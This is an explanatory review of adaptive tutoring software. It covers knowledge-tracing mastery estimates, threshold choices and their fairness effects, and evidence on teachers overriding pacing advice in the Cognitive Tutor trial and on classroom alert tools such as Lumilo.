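# When teachers override AI pacing advice and learning dashboards: reasons, accuracy and fairness

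## How software decides that a student is "behind", and what counts as an override

Adaptive learning software sets students exercises, marks the answers immediately and chooses what each student does next. Intelligent tutoring systems, one type of this software, also give feedback on each step of a problem and keep a running estimate of the skills a student has mastered. They use that estimate to make a pacing recommendation, which is the software's advice, or its default action, on when a student should move to new material, repeat material or start at another level. Teachers follow this on a dashboard, a screen that summarises students' activity and progress.

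Pacing software builds on "mastery learning", which the American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom proposed in 1968. Students reach a high standard on one topic before they start the next, and the time they take varies. Software can run a separate timetable for each of thirty students, which one teacher can hardly do, but it then takes over the teacher's judgement about when a student is ready to move on. Some teachers move students on when the software would have kept them practising, some hold students back, and some rarely open the dashboard. Whether they are right depends partly on what the software has inferred about the student, which is less than a progress bar suggests.

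### From answers to an estimate

Corbett and Anderson introduced the classic method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, in *Knowledge tracing* (1994). Neural networks now predict a student's next answer better. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors* (Zambrano, Zhang and Baker, 2024) reports that the older method is still the most used in practice because it is stable, predictable and easy to implement. It also produces a figure that teachers can interpret.

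The method treats each skill separately and assumes that a student either has it or lacks it. The software stores a probability that the student has the skill, and four numbers determine how that probability changes. The *prior* is the chance that a student knew the skill before the first exercise. The *guess* rate is the chance that a student without the skill answers correctly, and the *slip* rate is the chance that a student with the skill answers incorrectly. The *learning rate* is the chance that a student who lacks the skill learns it during one exercise. Developers usually find these numbers by fitting the model to earlier students' answers, and the standard version uses the same four for every student.

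Suppose the prior is 0.30, the guess rate is 0.20, the slip rate is 0.10 and the learning rate is 0.15, and a student gets her first exercise right. The probability that she knew the skill and did not slip is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and the probability that she did not know it and guessed correctly is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. Given her correct answer, the probability that she knew the skill is therefore 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66. The software then allows for the chance that she learned the skill while doing the exercise by adding 0.15 × the remaining 0.34, which raises the estimate to 0.71. It repeats both steps for each of two more correct answers.

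| Correct answer | Estimate before | After counting the answer | After allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Second | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Third | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

*Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) gives the middle step after a correct answer as P(1 − slip) ÷ [P(1 − slip) + (1 − P) × guess], where P is the estimate before the answer. After a wrong answer, slip replaces (1 − slip), and (1 − guess) replaces guess. If the student had got the third exercise wrong, her estimate would have dropped from 0.93 to about 0.68, and she would have needed two more correct answers to get back above 0.95.

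### The threshold

That 0.95 is the usual mastery threshold, meaning that the software lets a student move on once it estimates a 95% probability that she knows the skill. The figure goes back to Corbett and Anderson's work, but others have been used. *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier uses of 0.8, of 0.9 and of separate thresholds for separate topics. In the worked example, the choice among thresholds from 0.80 to 0.98 makes a difference of only one correct answer. The student moves on after two correct answers at 0.80 or 0.90, and after three at 0.95 or 0.98.

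The same threshold can give very different results when the underlying model changes. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, ran six models over four public sets of student records. In the American middle-school data, with the threshold at 0.80, students reached "mastery" in 89% of the student-and-skill combinations under Bayesian knowledge tracing and in 11% under a common neural model. Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates the probability that a student *knows* the skill, while the neural model's output is closer to the probability that she gets the next answer right. With the slip rate above, a student who certainly knows the skill still answers correctly only 90% of the time, so if a well-calibrated estimate of the next answer had to reach 0.95, no student would move on. A vendor that swaps models but keeps the threshold could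 change the pace of every class without telling any teacher.

Zhang and colleagues examined whether a mastery estimate of 0.95 is high enough in the model it was designed for, using data from Rori, a mathematics tutor that students in several African countries use over WhatsApp. Students who finished a lesson with an estimate of 0.98 or more got 83% of the next lesson right, compared with 69% for those who finished between 0.95 and 0.98. Most of that gap seems to reflect differences among the students, because it shrank to about four percentage points once the analysis allowed for differences among students and among problems. Even those four points may not be an effect of better mastery, since nobody had assigned students to a level.

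The shared parameters cause a worse problem for weaker students. Corbett and Anderson noticed at the start that a model that fits the average student overestimates below-average students, who then get less practice than they need. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, measured the effect on simulated students. Half learned slowly (a learning rate of 0.05) and half learned fast (0.30), and a single model fitted to the mixture determined when each could stop. It stopped 5.5% of the slow learners before they had learned the skill, compared with 0.3% of the fast learners. When each group had a model with its own learning rate, the figures were 3.0% and 2.0%.

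The software still does much better than no adaptation at all. Doroudi and Brunskill found that giving everyone the same number of exercises would make the gap between slow and fast learners equally small only if each student did about 46 unnecessary exercises, compared with about five under the adaptive rule. But they also simulated students who learn gradually, although the model assumes that learning happens all at once. The software then declared slow learners masters when they had, on average, a 49% chance of answering an item correctly, compared with 60% for fast learners. The size of this difference depends on the learning rates the researchers chose, but Corbett and Anderson saw a difference in the same direction in real students. This is awkward for the usual defence of teachers, because if software already moves weaker students on too early, a teacher who moves them on even earlier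 adds to the error.

### What the estimate leaves out

The standard model's only input is whether a student's answers are correct. In MATHia, a mathematics tutor for American middle and high schools, only the first attempt counts, and it counts as correct only if the student asked for no hint, as Stinar, Lee and colleagues explain in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*.

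A student who can solve the equation but cannot read the word problem around it produces a wrong answer. With the numbers above, one misread first exercise lowers the estimate from 0.30 to 0.19. Stinar and colleagues examined two years of MATHia data on 8,549 students in a district in the north-eastern United States. A separate program had predicted each student's reading level from the first few minutes of use, and the lowest quarter counted as "emerging readers". Their first-answer mastery rate was 0.687, compared with 0.776 for the other students. The model predicted both groups equally well on average but was biased on some skills.

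Zambrano and colleagues report a more reassuring result. Among 5,856 MATHia students, including 838 with special needs and 1,296 English learners, the model predicted students' next answers about equally well for every demographic group and for combinations of groups. But a model can correctly predict that a weak reader will miss the next word problem while the dashboard shows the miss as a gap in algebra. Equally accurate predictions don't establish why a student answered wrongly, which a teacher needs to know to choose between more algebra and help with reading. *Math and Reading Acquisition Co-Adaptive System*, from the US Institute of Education Sciences (IES), describes an IES-funded project to build alerts for teachers when a student in MATHia is probably having trouble with reading.

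Disability also affects the estimate only indirectly, through the student's right and wrong answers. None of the four parameters represents whether a student tires after ten minutes or normally has someone read the questions aloud.

The standard model does not account for forgetting, though some later versions do. *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) calls mastery "absorbing", meaning that a student who enters that state stays there. A student who reached 0.99 in October and then missed six weeks of school is still at 0.99 on returning in December. The software also has no record of work done on paper, at the board or in conversation, so a student who solved twenty equations in an exercise book last night starts the skill at the same 0.30 as everyone else.

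A teacher may well know about any of these things, but she may also be wrong, and the software will not correct her.

### Three meanings of "behind"

Calling a student "behind" requires a comparison, but a mastery estimate doesn't compare the student with other students or with a date. The word can refer to three different comparisons, which can easily give different results.

Some software counts a student as behind when she has completed fewer assignments than a calendar requires by that date. OOL, a provider of online courses, uses a pacing bar that works this way. OOL's *What is pacing?* explains that the bar sets a target number of assignments and shows green for "on pace", yellow for "slightly off pace" and red for "significantly off pace". The bar keeps advancing during school breaks. In a course of 180 short assignments over twenty weeks, with a two-week break in the middle, a bar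 that advanced evenly would move by nine assignments a week. A student who did ten a week whenever school was open would finish exactly on time. On the last day before the break, she would have done 90 assignments against a target of 81, putting her nine ahead. On her first day back, the target would be 99 and she would be nine behind, although still on course to finish on time. The bar may still be useful during the break, because the course's end date is fixed and a warning may get some students to work then.

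A student can be behind *classmates*, and by this measure somebody is always behind, however well the class is doing. For example, the "emerging reader" label in Stinar and colleagues' study marks the lowest quarter of students in each grade, so about a quarter would carry it even if everyone's reading improved. A student can also lose the label by changing schools.

A student can also be behind a *grade-level norm*, which is what children in that school year ought to know. The program i-Ready reports this kind of label. The norm does not change with the class or the school holidays, but it can be so far from a student's current level that it does not help a teacher choose the next day's exercise.

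Mastery rules and calendars also conflict within the same product. The rule keeps a student on a skill until the estimate passes 0.95, however many exercises that takes, while the calendar allows everyone the same number of weeks. Following the rule therefore makes a slow learner fall behind the calendar, and her teacher gets two pieces of automated advice that she cannot follow at the same time.

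### Where the student started

On any of these three standards, "behind" is a status label, meaning that it compares the student's current position with a fixed standard. A growth measure shows how far the student has moved from their starting point. The two can rank the same students in opposite orders. In an invented example, the target is lesson 60 by January.

| | Lesson at the start | Lesson in January | Lessons covered | Status label |
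|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 5 | 35 | 30 | behind |
| Student B | 45 | 61 | 16 | on pace |

Student A has covered nearly twice as many lessons as Student B but gets the worse label. If a teacher reads the label as a measure of effort, or of how well the teaching is working, she will misjudge both students.

But A may still need the grade-level content by the end of the year, because the next course will assume it and an examination may test it. Suppose the second half of the year is as long as the first and the final target is lesson 120. At the present rate, A will end the year at lesson 65, and the shortfall will grow from 25 lessons to 55. To reach the target, A would have to cover 85 lessons in the second half, close to three times the present pace. A teacher who looked only at growth could praise A all year and send a badly unprepared student into the next grade. The status label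 is therefore informative about A. It is least useful for B, whose label in January is green even though B, at 16 lessons per half-year, will finish at lesson 77, which is 43 short of the target.

Growth in lessons is also an imperfect measure, because early lessons may be shorter or easier, A may have known some of them already, and completing a lesson is not the same as learning a skill. But a teacher deciding whether to move A to another level needs both numbers, and a dashboard with one coloured bar shows only one.

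### Ignoring, adapting, overriding

The student who got her third exercise wrong now stands at 0.68, and by default the software will give her more exercises on the same skill. Her teacher *complies* if she considers this recommendation and lets it happen. The teacher *ignores* it if it plays no part in what she does, perhaps because she has not opened the dashboard. She *adapts* it if she keeps the aim but changes the means, for example by replacing the next few exercises with ten minutes on the same skill at the board. She *overrides* it if she replaces it with her own decision, in this case by unlocking the next unit.

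Appropriation is a broader term for teachers using a tool in their own ways, which may differ from what its designers intended. For example, a teacher might use the pacing report to pair quick students with slow ones, or take it to a meeting with parents. Neither use necessarily contradicts a recommendation.

These distinctions are hard to recover from software logs. When the software acts by default, the log is the same whether a teacher complies or ignores it. If the software only advises, a teacher who weighed the advice and rejected it cannot be distinguished from one who never saw it. *Conceptualizing Teacher Recipience of Analytics Dashboards* (Koh, Jonathan and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper without data of its own, includes "wait-and-see" among the moves a teacher may make after reading a dashboard, alongside targeted action and reflective adjustment. A teacher may therefore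 have made a considered decision to wait even when the log shows no action.

Trust and reliance can differ for a similar reason. Trust is a teacher's belief that the advice is sound, and reliance is acting on it. A teacher may believe that the student at 0.68 needs more practice and still move her on because the whole class starts the next chapter on Monday. Another may think the estimates are nonsense but follow them exactly because the school requires it. A survey about trust would not show what either teacher does, and a count of overrides would wrongly suggest that the first teacher distrusts the software and the second trusts it.

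### What would make an override a good one

If the teacher unlocks the next unit and the student fails it, the override was not necessarily a mistake. She might also have failed the unit after ten more exercises, or given up during them. Judging the override requires knowing what would have happened to the same student without it, which is almost never observed.

Comparing students whom teachers moved on with students whom they left alone is a poor way to judge overrides, because teachers choose whom to move. Overrides will look better than they are if teachers pick students who they can tell are stronger than the software estimates, and worse if they pick students who have been stuck for weeks and have run out of time. The records seldom show which kind of student a teacher picked. Random assignment avoids this problem, and researchers have used it to test the software's own rule. Meng and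 colleagues cite an experiment by Matayoshi and colleagues (2025) in the tutoring system ALEKS, in which a stricter mastery rule modestly improved retention, by amounts that varied across students and subjects. That result helps in deciding where to set a threshold, but it doesn't show whether a particular teacher was right to override it for a particular student.

Some overrides reflect a teacher's priorities rather than a disagreement about facts. Doroudi and Brunskill point out that a threshold expresses a trade-off between students who move on without the skill and students who do exercises they did not need. Meng and colleagues scored each threshold by the share of correct answers just after students advance, minus a penalty for extra practice and another for students who never advance. They tried thirty combinations of penalties. In nine of them, the best threshold was 0.50, the lowest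 they tested, for both Bayesian knowledge tracing and the neural models. In seven others, the neural models did best at an average threshold of 0.90 or more. A teacher who moves a student on at 0.68 may have misjudged the student, or she may agree with the software's estimate but give more weight to lost weeks.

Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, call a tutoring system equitable if it brings every student to mastery of all the skills in the shortest time possible for that student. They concede that no system can fully meet this standard, because it would need rich information about each student from the first exercise, and they knew of no public dataset that contains it. Teachers have a good deal of this information, which is probably the best argument in principle for letting them override the software.

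For weaker students, though, the same override can help in one way and harm in another. In Meng and colleagues' data, students with the strongest earlier records reached the threshold up to 3.26 times as often as those with the weakest. A strict rule can therefore keep weaker students from new material, and a teacher who lifts it gives them access. These past records do not show how a looser rule would have affected learning. In Doroudi and Brunskill's simulations, however, it was the weaker students who moved on without the skill. A teacher's overrides can also be unfair even when each decision is easy to defend. If she unlocks the next unit for a confident student at 0.68 but keeps a quiet student at 0.68 practising, only a comparison of the two decisions would show that she had applied different standards.

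## Teachers who moved students past unmastered algebra: Cognitive Tutor

Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a course from the American company Carnegie Learning and a forerunner of MATHia, combines a textbook with tutoring software. The software uses knowledge tracing to estimate when a student has mastered a topic, but a teacher can move the student elsewhere in the course regardless of the estimate. Logs from a large randomised trial show how often teachers did this, and researchers have used them to estimate the harm to students.

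### The trial

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran the trial from 2007 to 2010. It was among the first effectiveness trials to win a competitive grant from the US Department of Education's research arm (Sales and Pane, 2018). An effectiveness trial tests a product under ordinary conditions, so the company and the researchers gave schools only the support they would normally get outside a study. The trial included 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states, with about 25,500 students. The researchers matched similar schools, then randomly assigned them to Cognitive Tutor or their existing algebra course. Each school took part for two years, with a new group of students in the second.

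In the first year, the high schools using Cognitive Tutor did no better than the others. In the second year, their students scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on an algebra test, enough to move a student from the middle of the comparison group to about its 58th percentile. The researchers detected no effect among middle-school students.

Schools were randomly assigned to the course, so the 0.2 figure is good evidence about the course as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about anything teachers did with the course, because overrides were not randomly assigned.

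In *Mastery Learning in Practice*, Israni, Pane and Sales (2018) used the software's logs to study the overrides. They kept the 18 high schools in the Cognitive Tutor group whose logs covered at least 80% of students in both years. That left 4,460 students, about three-quarters of the high-school students who had the course. Of these, 72% were in Texas and Kentucky, so the overall figures depend heavily on those two states.

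### Four ways out of a section

The software divides algebra into units, each unit into sections, and each section into a handful of skills. A student is supposed to work on one section until the software judges that she has mastered all its skills, and then go on to the next. In practice a section could end in four ways:

- The student *mastered* it.
- The software *promoted* her, because she had used up all the section's problems without mastering its skills.
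- A teacher *reassigned* her to another section, later or earlier in the course.
- The section was her *final* one, because the school year ended or she stopped using the software partway through it.

| How the section ended | Year 1 | Share | Year 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 113,374 | 84.7% | 79,874 | 80.8% |
| Promoted by the software | 17,561 | 13.1% | 14,477 | 14.7% |
| Reassigned by a teacher | 1,082 | 0.8% | 2,042 | 2.1% |
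| Final | 1,796 | 1.3% | 2,412 | 2.4% |
| All sections | 133,813 | 100% | 98,805 | 100% |

Only reassignment is an override in the sense used here, and it was rare. The software moved students past unmastered material about sixteen times as often as teachers did in the first year and seven times as often in the second. So a teacher who reassigned a struggling student was often not taking away her chance to master the section, because the student might have worked through the remaining problems, failed to master the skills and moved on anyway.

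In Texas, reassignments rose from 3% of sections to 14%, while the share of sections that students mastered fell from 84% to 59%. Texas accounted for well over half of all reassignments in both years. Outside Texas, the rate roughly doubled, from 0.4% to 0.9%. Louisiana's teachers made only 14 reassignments in more than 22,000 sections over the two years, while the software promoted students there about 3,500 times.

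Schools could also change the standard course before any teacher moved an individual student. Carnegie Learning would reorder or omit units to fit state standards, local teaching plans or testing dates. In the second year some high schools, mostly in Texas, Michigan and Kentucky, asked for such customised versions, and Texas switched to them almost entirely. As a result, more students that year worked on "Linear Equations with Variables on Both Sides" than on any of the six units that come before it in the standard order. In customised versions, teachers ended 3% of Algebra I sections by reassigning the student, compared with 1.4% in the standard version. Israni and colleagues suggest that some schools and teachers were generally sceptical of the company's curriculum. But a fixed exam date would give a school a reason to reorder the course and its teachers a reason to hurry students through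 it, even if they all thought the curriculum sound.

### What the teachers seem to have been doing

The logs record each move and its date but not the reason. Israni and colleagues inferred reasons from where the teacher sent the student, the time of year, and what the rest of the class was doing. They looked most closely at Texas, Kentucky and Michigan, which had the most reassignments, and found three patterns.

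Some teachers moved students forward who had fallen behind their classmates. In about 40% of reassignments, at least three-quarters of the student's classmates had already left the section by mastering it or by promotion. The most common destination was the next unit in the course, which accounted for 52% of reassignments in the first year and 24% in the second. Moves to another section of the same unit made up only 15% and 18%. Skipping to the next unit looks more like an attempt to help the student catch up than a response to one badly designed section, because a teacher worried only about that section would more naturally have chosen another on the same topic.

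Other teachers moved a whole class on the same day, which overrode the software's separate timetable for each student. This became much more common in Texas in the second year. Examinations may have prompted some reassignments. In the first year, 991 of the 1,082 reassignments fell in January or later, and in Texas most came in the second half of both school years. But reassignment rose fairly steadily over the two years, so a simpler explanation may be that teachers took time to learn how to use the feature. Michigan's teachers also made 245 of their 275 second-year reassignments before January, most of them in September and October, when examination pressure is an unlikely cause.

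A third practice was to move nearly every student out of particular sections. Most of the evidence for it comes from Michigan in the second year, where in 65% of reassignments at least three-quarters of the student's classmates were also reassigned out of the section at some point or never worked on it. Single units elsewhere in the data show a similar pattern. In the first year, all 62 students whom teachers moved out of "Quadratic Models & Area" went to "Exponents". In the second year, 76% of the students whom teachers moved out of a probability section went to another probability section, and all of these students came from the first three of the unit's seven sections. Their teachers apparently wanted them to learn probability but objected to something about the way the unit began.

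The logs record these decisions under the same code, but they differ in kind. Moving one straggler ahead is a judgement about that student, moving the whole class is a decision about the schedule, and clearing a section is a judgement about the software's content.

Teachers seem hardly ever to have moved one student ahead because she already knew the work. If a teacher had done so, for example after seeing her do the work on paper, slower classmates would have mastered the same section later. Israni and colleagues found it exceedingly rare for any student to master a section, or to reach its end by promotion, after a teacher had reassigned a classmate out of it. Teachers may instead have moved whole classes past material that they considered easy.

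### School mattered more than student

Only teachers could reassign a student, but the school explains much more of the variation in reassignment than the teacher's classroom does. Israni and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each state, school, classroom, student and unit its own tendency towards reassignment, then compared how much these tendencies vary. School accounted for 30% of the variation in the first year and 43% in the second, while the student accounted for 3% and 1%.

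These percentages may be too high. In this type of model, the variance left over after accounting for all five sources is fixed by convention at the variance of the standard logistic distribution. Israni and colleagues twice give that value as π/3 (about 1.05), but it is actually π²/3 (about 3.29). The percentages are unaffected if this is only a misprint, but if they calculated with π/3, the leftover variance should be about three times as large and the shares of all five sources are too high. The table shows the approximate shares in that case.

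| Source of variation | Year 1, as reported | Year 1, with π²/3 | Year 2, as reported | Year 2, with π²/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 30% | 20% | 43% | 33% |
| State | 20% | 13% | 21% | 16% |
| Unit | 16% | 11% | 14% | 11% |
| Classroom | 7% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Student | 3% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Left over | 24% | 50% | 15% | 36% |

The correction shrinks all five shares in a year by the same factor, so their order stays the same, with school first and student last. Israni and colleagues conclude that teachers' decisions mostly followed school or state policies. Kentucky is an exception in the second year, when the classroom accounted for half of the variation there (as reported), so some Kentucky teachers evidently made their own decisions.

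The 1% share for students is evidence against teachers repeatedly picking out the same few students, but it doesn't show that teachers ignored what individual students needed. The model gives each student one constant tendency for the whole year, so the share measures only whether some students were more prone to reassignment than their classmates in every section. Suppose a teacher moves Ana on in October because she is stuck on graphs, and Ben in March because he is stuck on exponents. Both decisions respond to an individual, but neither student has a lasting tendency, so the model counts most of what happened as leftover variation.

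The school's large share raises a question of fairness. Two students equally stuck on the same section could have very different chances of being reassigned depending on which school they attended, and a student in Louisiana had almost no chance. This put the Louisiana student at a disadvantage only if reassignment helps.

There is also a hint of unequal treatment within schools. Of the student characteristics Israni and colleagues had on record, Hispanic ethnicity was the second-best predictor of reassignment, after pretest score. They report this only as a benchmark for another calculation and don't say whether teachers moved Hispanic students more or less often.

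### Did it hurt the students?

Israni and colleagues compared students whom a teacher had reassigned at least once with classmates whom the teacher had never reassigned. They adjusted for pretest scores, race, sex, grade, special-education and gifted status, eligibility for free or cheaper school meals, and whether English was the student's second language. The reassigned students scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on the final algebra test, with a 95% margin of error of 0.06. This gap is about three-quarters the size of the effect of the whole course in its good year.

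The estimate hardly depends on how many times a teacher moved the student. It was −0.15 for one reassignment, −0.16 for two, −0.08 for three and −0.14 for four or more, but the last two groups had so few students that the margins of error are larger than the estimates. If each reassignment did separate damage, the loss should grow with the number of reassignments. It did not, which is weak evidence that the estimate partly reflects what kind of student gets reassigned.

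This suspicion is natural, because many of the reassigned students had fallen behind. Two classmates might have the same pretest score in September. One misses most of November through illness and is still on linear graphs in February when everybody else has finished them, so the teacher moves her on. She then scores lower than her classmate on the final test. She might well have done so without the move, because of the algebra she missed, but an analysis that adjusts only for pretest scores would attribute the difference to the reassignment.

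A hidden cause of this kind, which affects both who gets the treatment and how they do afterwards, is called an unmeasured confounder. Israni and colleagues calculated how far one could distort their result, using the characteristics they had measured as benchmarks. If the confounder were as strong as the pretest, the margin would widen from 0.06 to 0.14, and the effect could lie between −0.29 and −0.01. If it predicted test scores only as well as second-language status does, and reassignment only as well as Hispanic ethnicity does, the margin would be 0.07 and the range −0.22 to −0.08. They conclude that confounding may matter a good deal but probably does not explain the whole difference.

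This is a fair summary of the calculation, but I would not rely on it as heavily as the numbers seem to warrant, because the pretest may be a poor benchmark.

Adjusting for the pretest and all the other characteristics moved the estimate only from −0.14 to −0.15. Pretests predict final scores well, so this one would probably have moved the estimate further if it had also predicted well which classmates the teacher would move. A teacher who reassigns a student in February is reacting to weeks of slow progress, which may predict both the reassignment and the final score better than a test from the start of the year. The range that ends at −0.01 does not allow for a confounder that strong.

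The comparison also leaves out much of what teachers did. It measures students against their own classmates, so a class in which the teacher reassigned every student at least once adds nothing to the estimate. The −0.15 therefore mainly describes teachers who moved some students and not others. If moving the whole class together made a teacher's lessons easier to follow, every student would have benefited and the comparison would not show it.

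Across the whole sample, students with more reassignments tended to gain more between the pretest and the final test. Among classmates, however, those with more reassignments tended to gain less. This is probably because classes in which teachers reassigned freely gained more on average than other classes, for whatever reason.

The estimated effect also varied between classrooms, with a standard deviation of 0.18 around an average of −0.15. It was negative in most classrooms and positive in some. If the effects follow a bell curve, reassignment helped in about one classroom in five. Differences between students may explain some of this variation, but we would also expect it if moving a student on is sometimes a good decision and more often a bad one.

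The −0.15 figure comes from the 2018 analysis. Sales and Pane later wrote a separate paper on the question, *The effect of teachers reassigning students to new Cognitive Tutor sections*, which Rafferty, Whitehill and colleagues (2020) list among the best paper nominees in *Proceedings of the 13th International Conference on Educational Data Mining*. It is worth reading alongside the 2018 analysis for anyone relying on the figure.

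### The course worked when teachers followed it less

Scores rose in the second year, when teachers followed the course less closely, which is not what we would expect if leaving sections early did harm. The median student spent 24 hours on the software that year, compared with 33 the year before, and worked 228 problems, compared with 309. Students mastered a smaller share of their sections, teachers reassigned more than twice as large a share, and several schools had rearranged the course.

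This does not show that the departures caused the improvement. The students were different in the second year, and the teachers had taught the course once before. The teachers may have become better at teaching from the textbook, which is half of the product and is not recorded in the logs. Israni and colleagues suggest that teachers may also have learned which students the software suited and had those students use it more. Reassignment ended only 2% of sections in the second year, so it is unlikely to have determined the result.

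Other signs suggest that mastery may not be what made the course work. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms in a Randomized Effectiveness Trial of the Cognitive Tutor*, Sales and Pane asked which second-year high-school students gained most from it. Students in the comparison schools never used the software, so the researchers used their backgrounds and earlier scores to predict how they would have used it. They then compared each type of user with similar students who did not have the course. Students who encountered more than 27 sections gained about 0.30 standard deviations, while those who encountered fewer had no detectable gain.

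This result shows which students benefited from the course, but not whether a slow student would have benefited more if her teacher had hurried her along. Students who get through many sections are likely to differ from those who get through few, and randomisation does not remove that difference. A teacher could still take the result as a reason to push stragglers forward, since a student who stays on linear graphs until May will never see exponents, which may be on the final test.

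In the same analysis, the third of students who needed the fewest hints and made the fewest errors gained 0.30, while the third who needed the most help had no detectable gain. This finding has been less stable. In Israni and colleagues' summary of the analyses up to 2016, students who needed an average amount of help gained the most.

Sales and Pane also studied mastery directly and, according to Israni and colleagues' summary, found that students who were likely to master the sections they worked on may have gained less from the course than students who were not. One would expect the reverse if mastery caused the gains, but students who mastered everything may have been working on material that was too easy for them. In the log data, students mastered 92% of sections in the remedial course that precedes Algebra I, 83% in Algebra I, and 75% in more advanced courses.

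None of this contradicts the −0.15, because the comparisons are different. A student who often gets stuck may gain more from Cognitive Tutor than a quick student does, but still lose something when her teacher takes her out of a section halfway through.

A teacher who skips one unit to make time for another probably expects her students to do worse on some questions and better on others, and a single test score may also hide these differences. *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems*, by Sales, Prihar and colleagues, estimated the effects of Cognitive Tutor and another tutoring system, ASSISTments, on individual test problems and found that the effects vary. The same kind of analysis could show whether giving priority to a unit had the results teachers wanted.

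### How much does the cut-off matter?

*Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, by Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues, gives the details of the ALEKS experiment on stricter and looser mastery rules. ALEKS covers mathematics, chemistry and other subjects, and has over seven million users. The researchers work for its owner, McGraw Hill, which has a commercial interest in the result, but few outsiders could run such an experiment on a product of that size.

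ALEKS uses points instead of a probability. A correct answer earns one point, or two if it directly follows another correct answer, and a wrong answer usually loses one. Some topics require five points and others only three. A student who makes no mistakes reaches three points with two correct answers and five with three, so the stricter rule can add as little as one problem.

The software normally applies the lenient rule to topics that the student may already know, according to an initial assessment, and the strict rule to topics that she probably doesn't. From April 2023 to November 2024, ALEKS instead picked the rule at random for one topic in ten. The researchers then used occasional extra questions in later assessments to check whether students still remembered the topic.

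The strict rule's modest advantage in retention shrank over time. An earlier study by the same group compared topics just above and just below the point where the software switches rules, and also found only modest differences.

The ordinary ALEKS records would have led to the badly wrong conclusion that less practice makes people remember more. In the earlier study's data, students at the end of the period answered just under 70% of questions correctly on topics with the lenient rule, compared with about 55% on the others. This was because the software had given the lenient rule to topics that students found easier or already knew. Teachers who choose which students to reassign create the same problem for Israni and colleagues, probably in the opposite direction, because they often choose students who are struggling. The ALEKS researchers knew the rule behind the software's choice and could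 replace it with random assignment, but a teacher's decision follows no such rule.

The experiment gives some support for moving a student on when she is one correct answer short of mastery. It gives much less support for doing so after three weeks without progress, since even the lenient rule in ALEKS requires some success first. It also tested memory of single topics, so it cannot show what happens to a student who starts exponents without having understood linear equations. The Cognitive Tutor analysis counts a student who was one answer short and a student who was nowhere near mastery as one reassignment each, and the −0.15 is an average over both kinds.

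## Whom teachers help when software shows who is stuck: Lumilo and MATHia

Teachers in the Cognitive Tutor trial seldom moved a student to another section. In any class that uses tutoring software, teachers much more often decide which student to help next. Some software shows the teacher who seems to be stuck, usually with a symbol or a word beside the student's name and no recommendation. The teacher then decides whether to walk over, and can disagree with the alert by going to another student.

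### Symbols above students' heads

Lumilo is an application for mixed-reality glasses, which add images to the wearer's view of the room. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it for teachers whose classes use Lynnette, an intelligent tutoring system for linear equations. García Mathewson (2018), in *These Glasses Give Teachers Superpowers*, describes a teacher near Pittsburgh who saw smiley faces, question marks, exclamation points and Zzzs floating above his students' heads. When he tapped the air, a student's screen appeared in front of him. Only the teacher sees these symbols and screens, not the students.

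Simple rules can produce symbols like these. *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (Jin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) defines four of Lumilo's indicators as follows.

| Indicator | Rule |
|---|---|
| Idle | No action in the software for two minutes or more |
| Struggle | Three or more attempts to master a skill without success, despite the software's help |
| Misuse | Rapid guessing, overuse of hints or other ways of gaming the software |
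| Doing well | Errors in fewer than 20% of the last ten actions |

A student labeled "doing well" has made at most one error in her last ten actions, which is easier to achieve on easy problems. A student labeled "idle" may be asleep or working on paper. The definition of struggle has also varied. In Lumilo, it came to include a high recent error rate, avoiding hints, and staying stuck after using hints properly. Lumilo's question mark glowed brighter the longer the student was stuck.

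### What teachers asked for and what they refused

*Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* (Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, 2019) describes how Lumilo's designers worked with teachers from the start. They began with ten middle-school mathematics teachers who had used adaptive software, and asked five of them what superpowers would help them in class. All five wanted to see students' thought processes, to know who was truly stuck, and to know who was "almost there" and needed only a nudge. "Knowing whether students really know something", which is roughly what a mastery estimate offers, ranked below most of the other common ideas. Some teachers said that a percentage gave them little to act on, but that seeing a student's reasoning would let them step in where it went wrong.

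Teachers wanted to know who was truly stuck because, they said, students often raise their hands without needing help, and many of those who need it most never do. They also complained that they had learned little from earlier reports. One gave the example of a student who makes slow progress only because she is so deliberate. An alert about her would be accurate but useless, because her teacher already knows she works slowly. Teachers wanted the software to notify them only when a student departed from what they expected.

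The teachers also asked for control. Some wanted to freeze every screen while they explained something to the class, or to put the same quiz problem on every screen to see whether the explanation had worked. Others wanted to change the software when it rejected the notation they taught.

The teachers did not want a system that would tell them to spend less time with some students and more with others. One said, "I don't need that… to remind me it's time to move on." They objected partly because they valued their autonomy, but they also had conflicting aims. They wanted to help the students who were furthest behind, but also to help those who were close to finishing. One teacher admitted that students who were almost there would probably get there without him, but said he would find it demotivating to spend all his time with those who were struggling. A system that optimised his time would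 have to set the balance between these aims for him.

Teachers objected less to advice once they had worn a working prototype. They found it stressful to choose between many alerts at once, and they consistently said that explicit recommendations would help them decide whom to help and how. So a teacher's objection to advice in an interview may not predict what she wants while teaching thirty students. The kind of advice may also matter, because suggesting an opening question to ask a stuck student interferes less with a teacher's judgement than telling her to leave a student.

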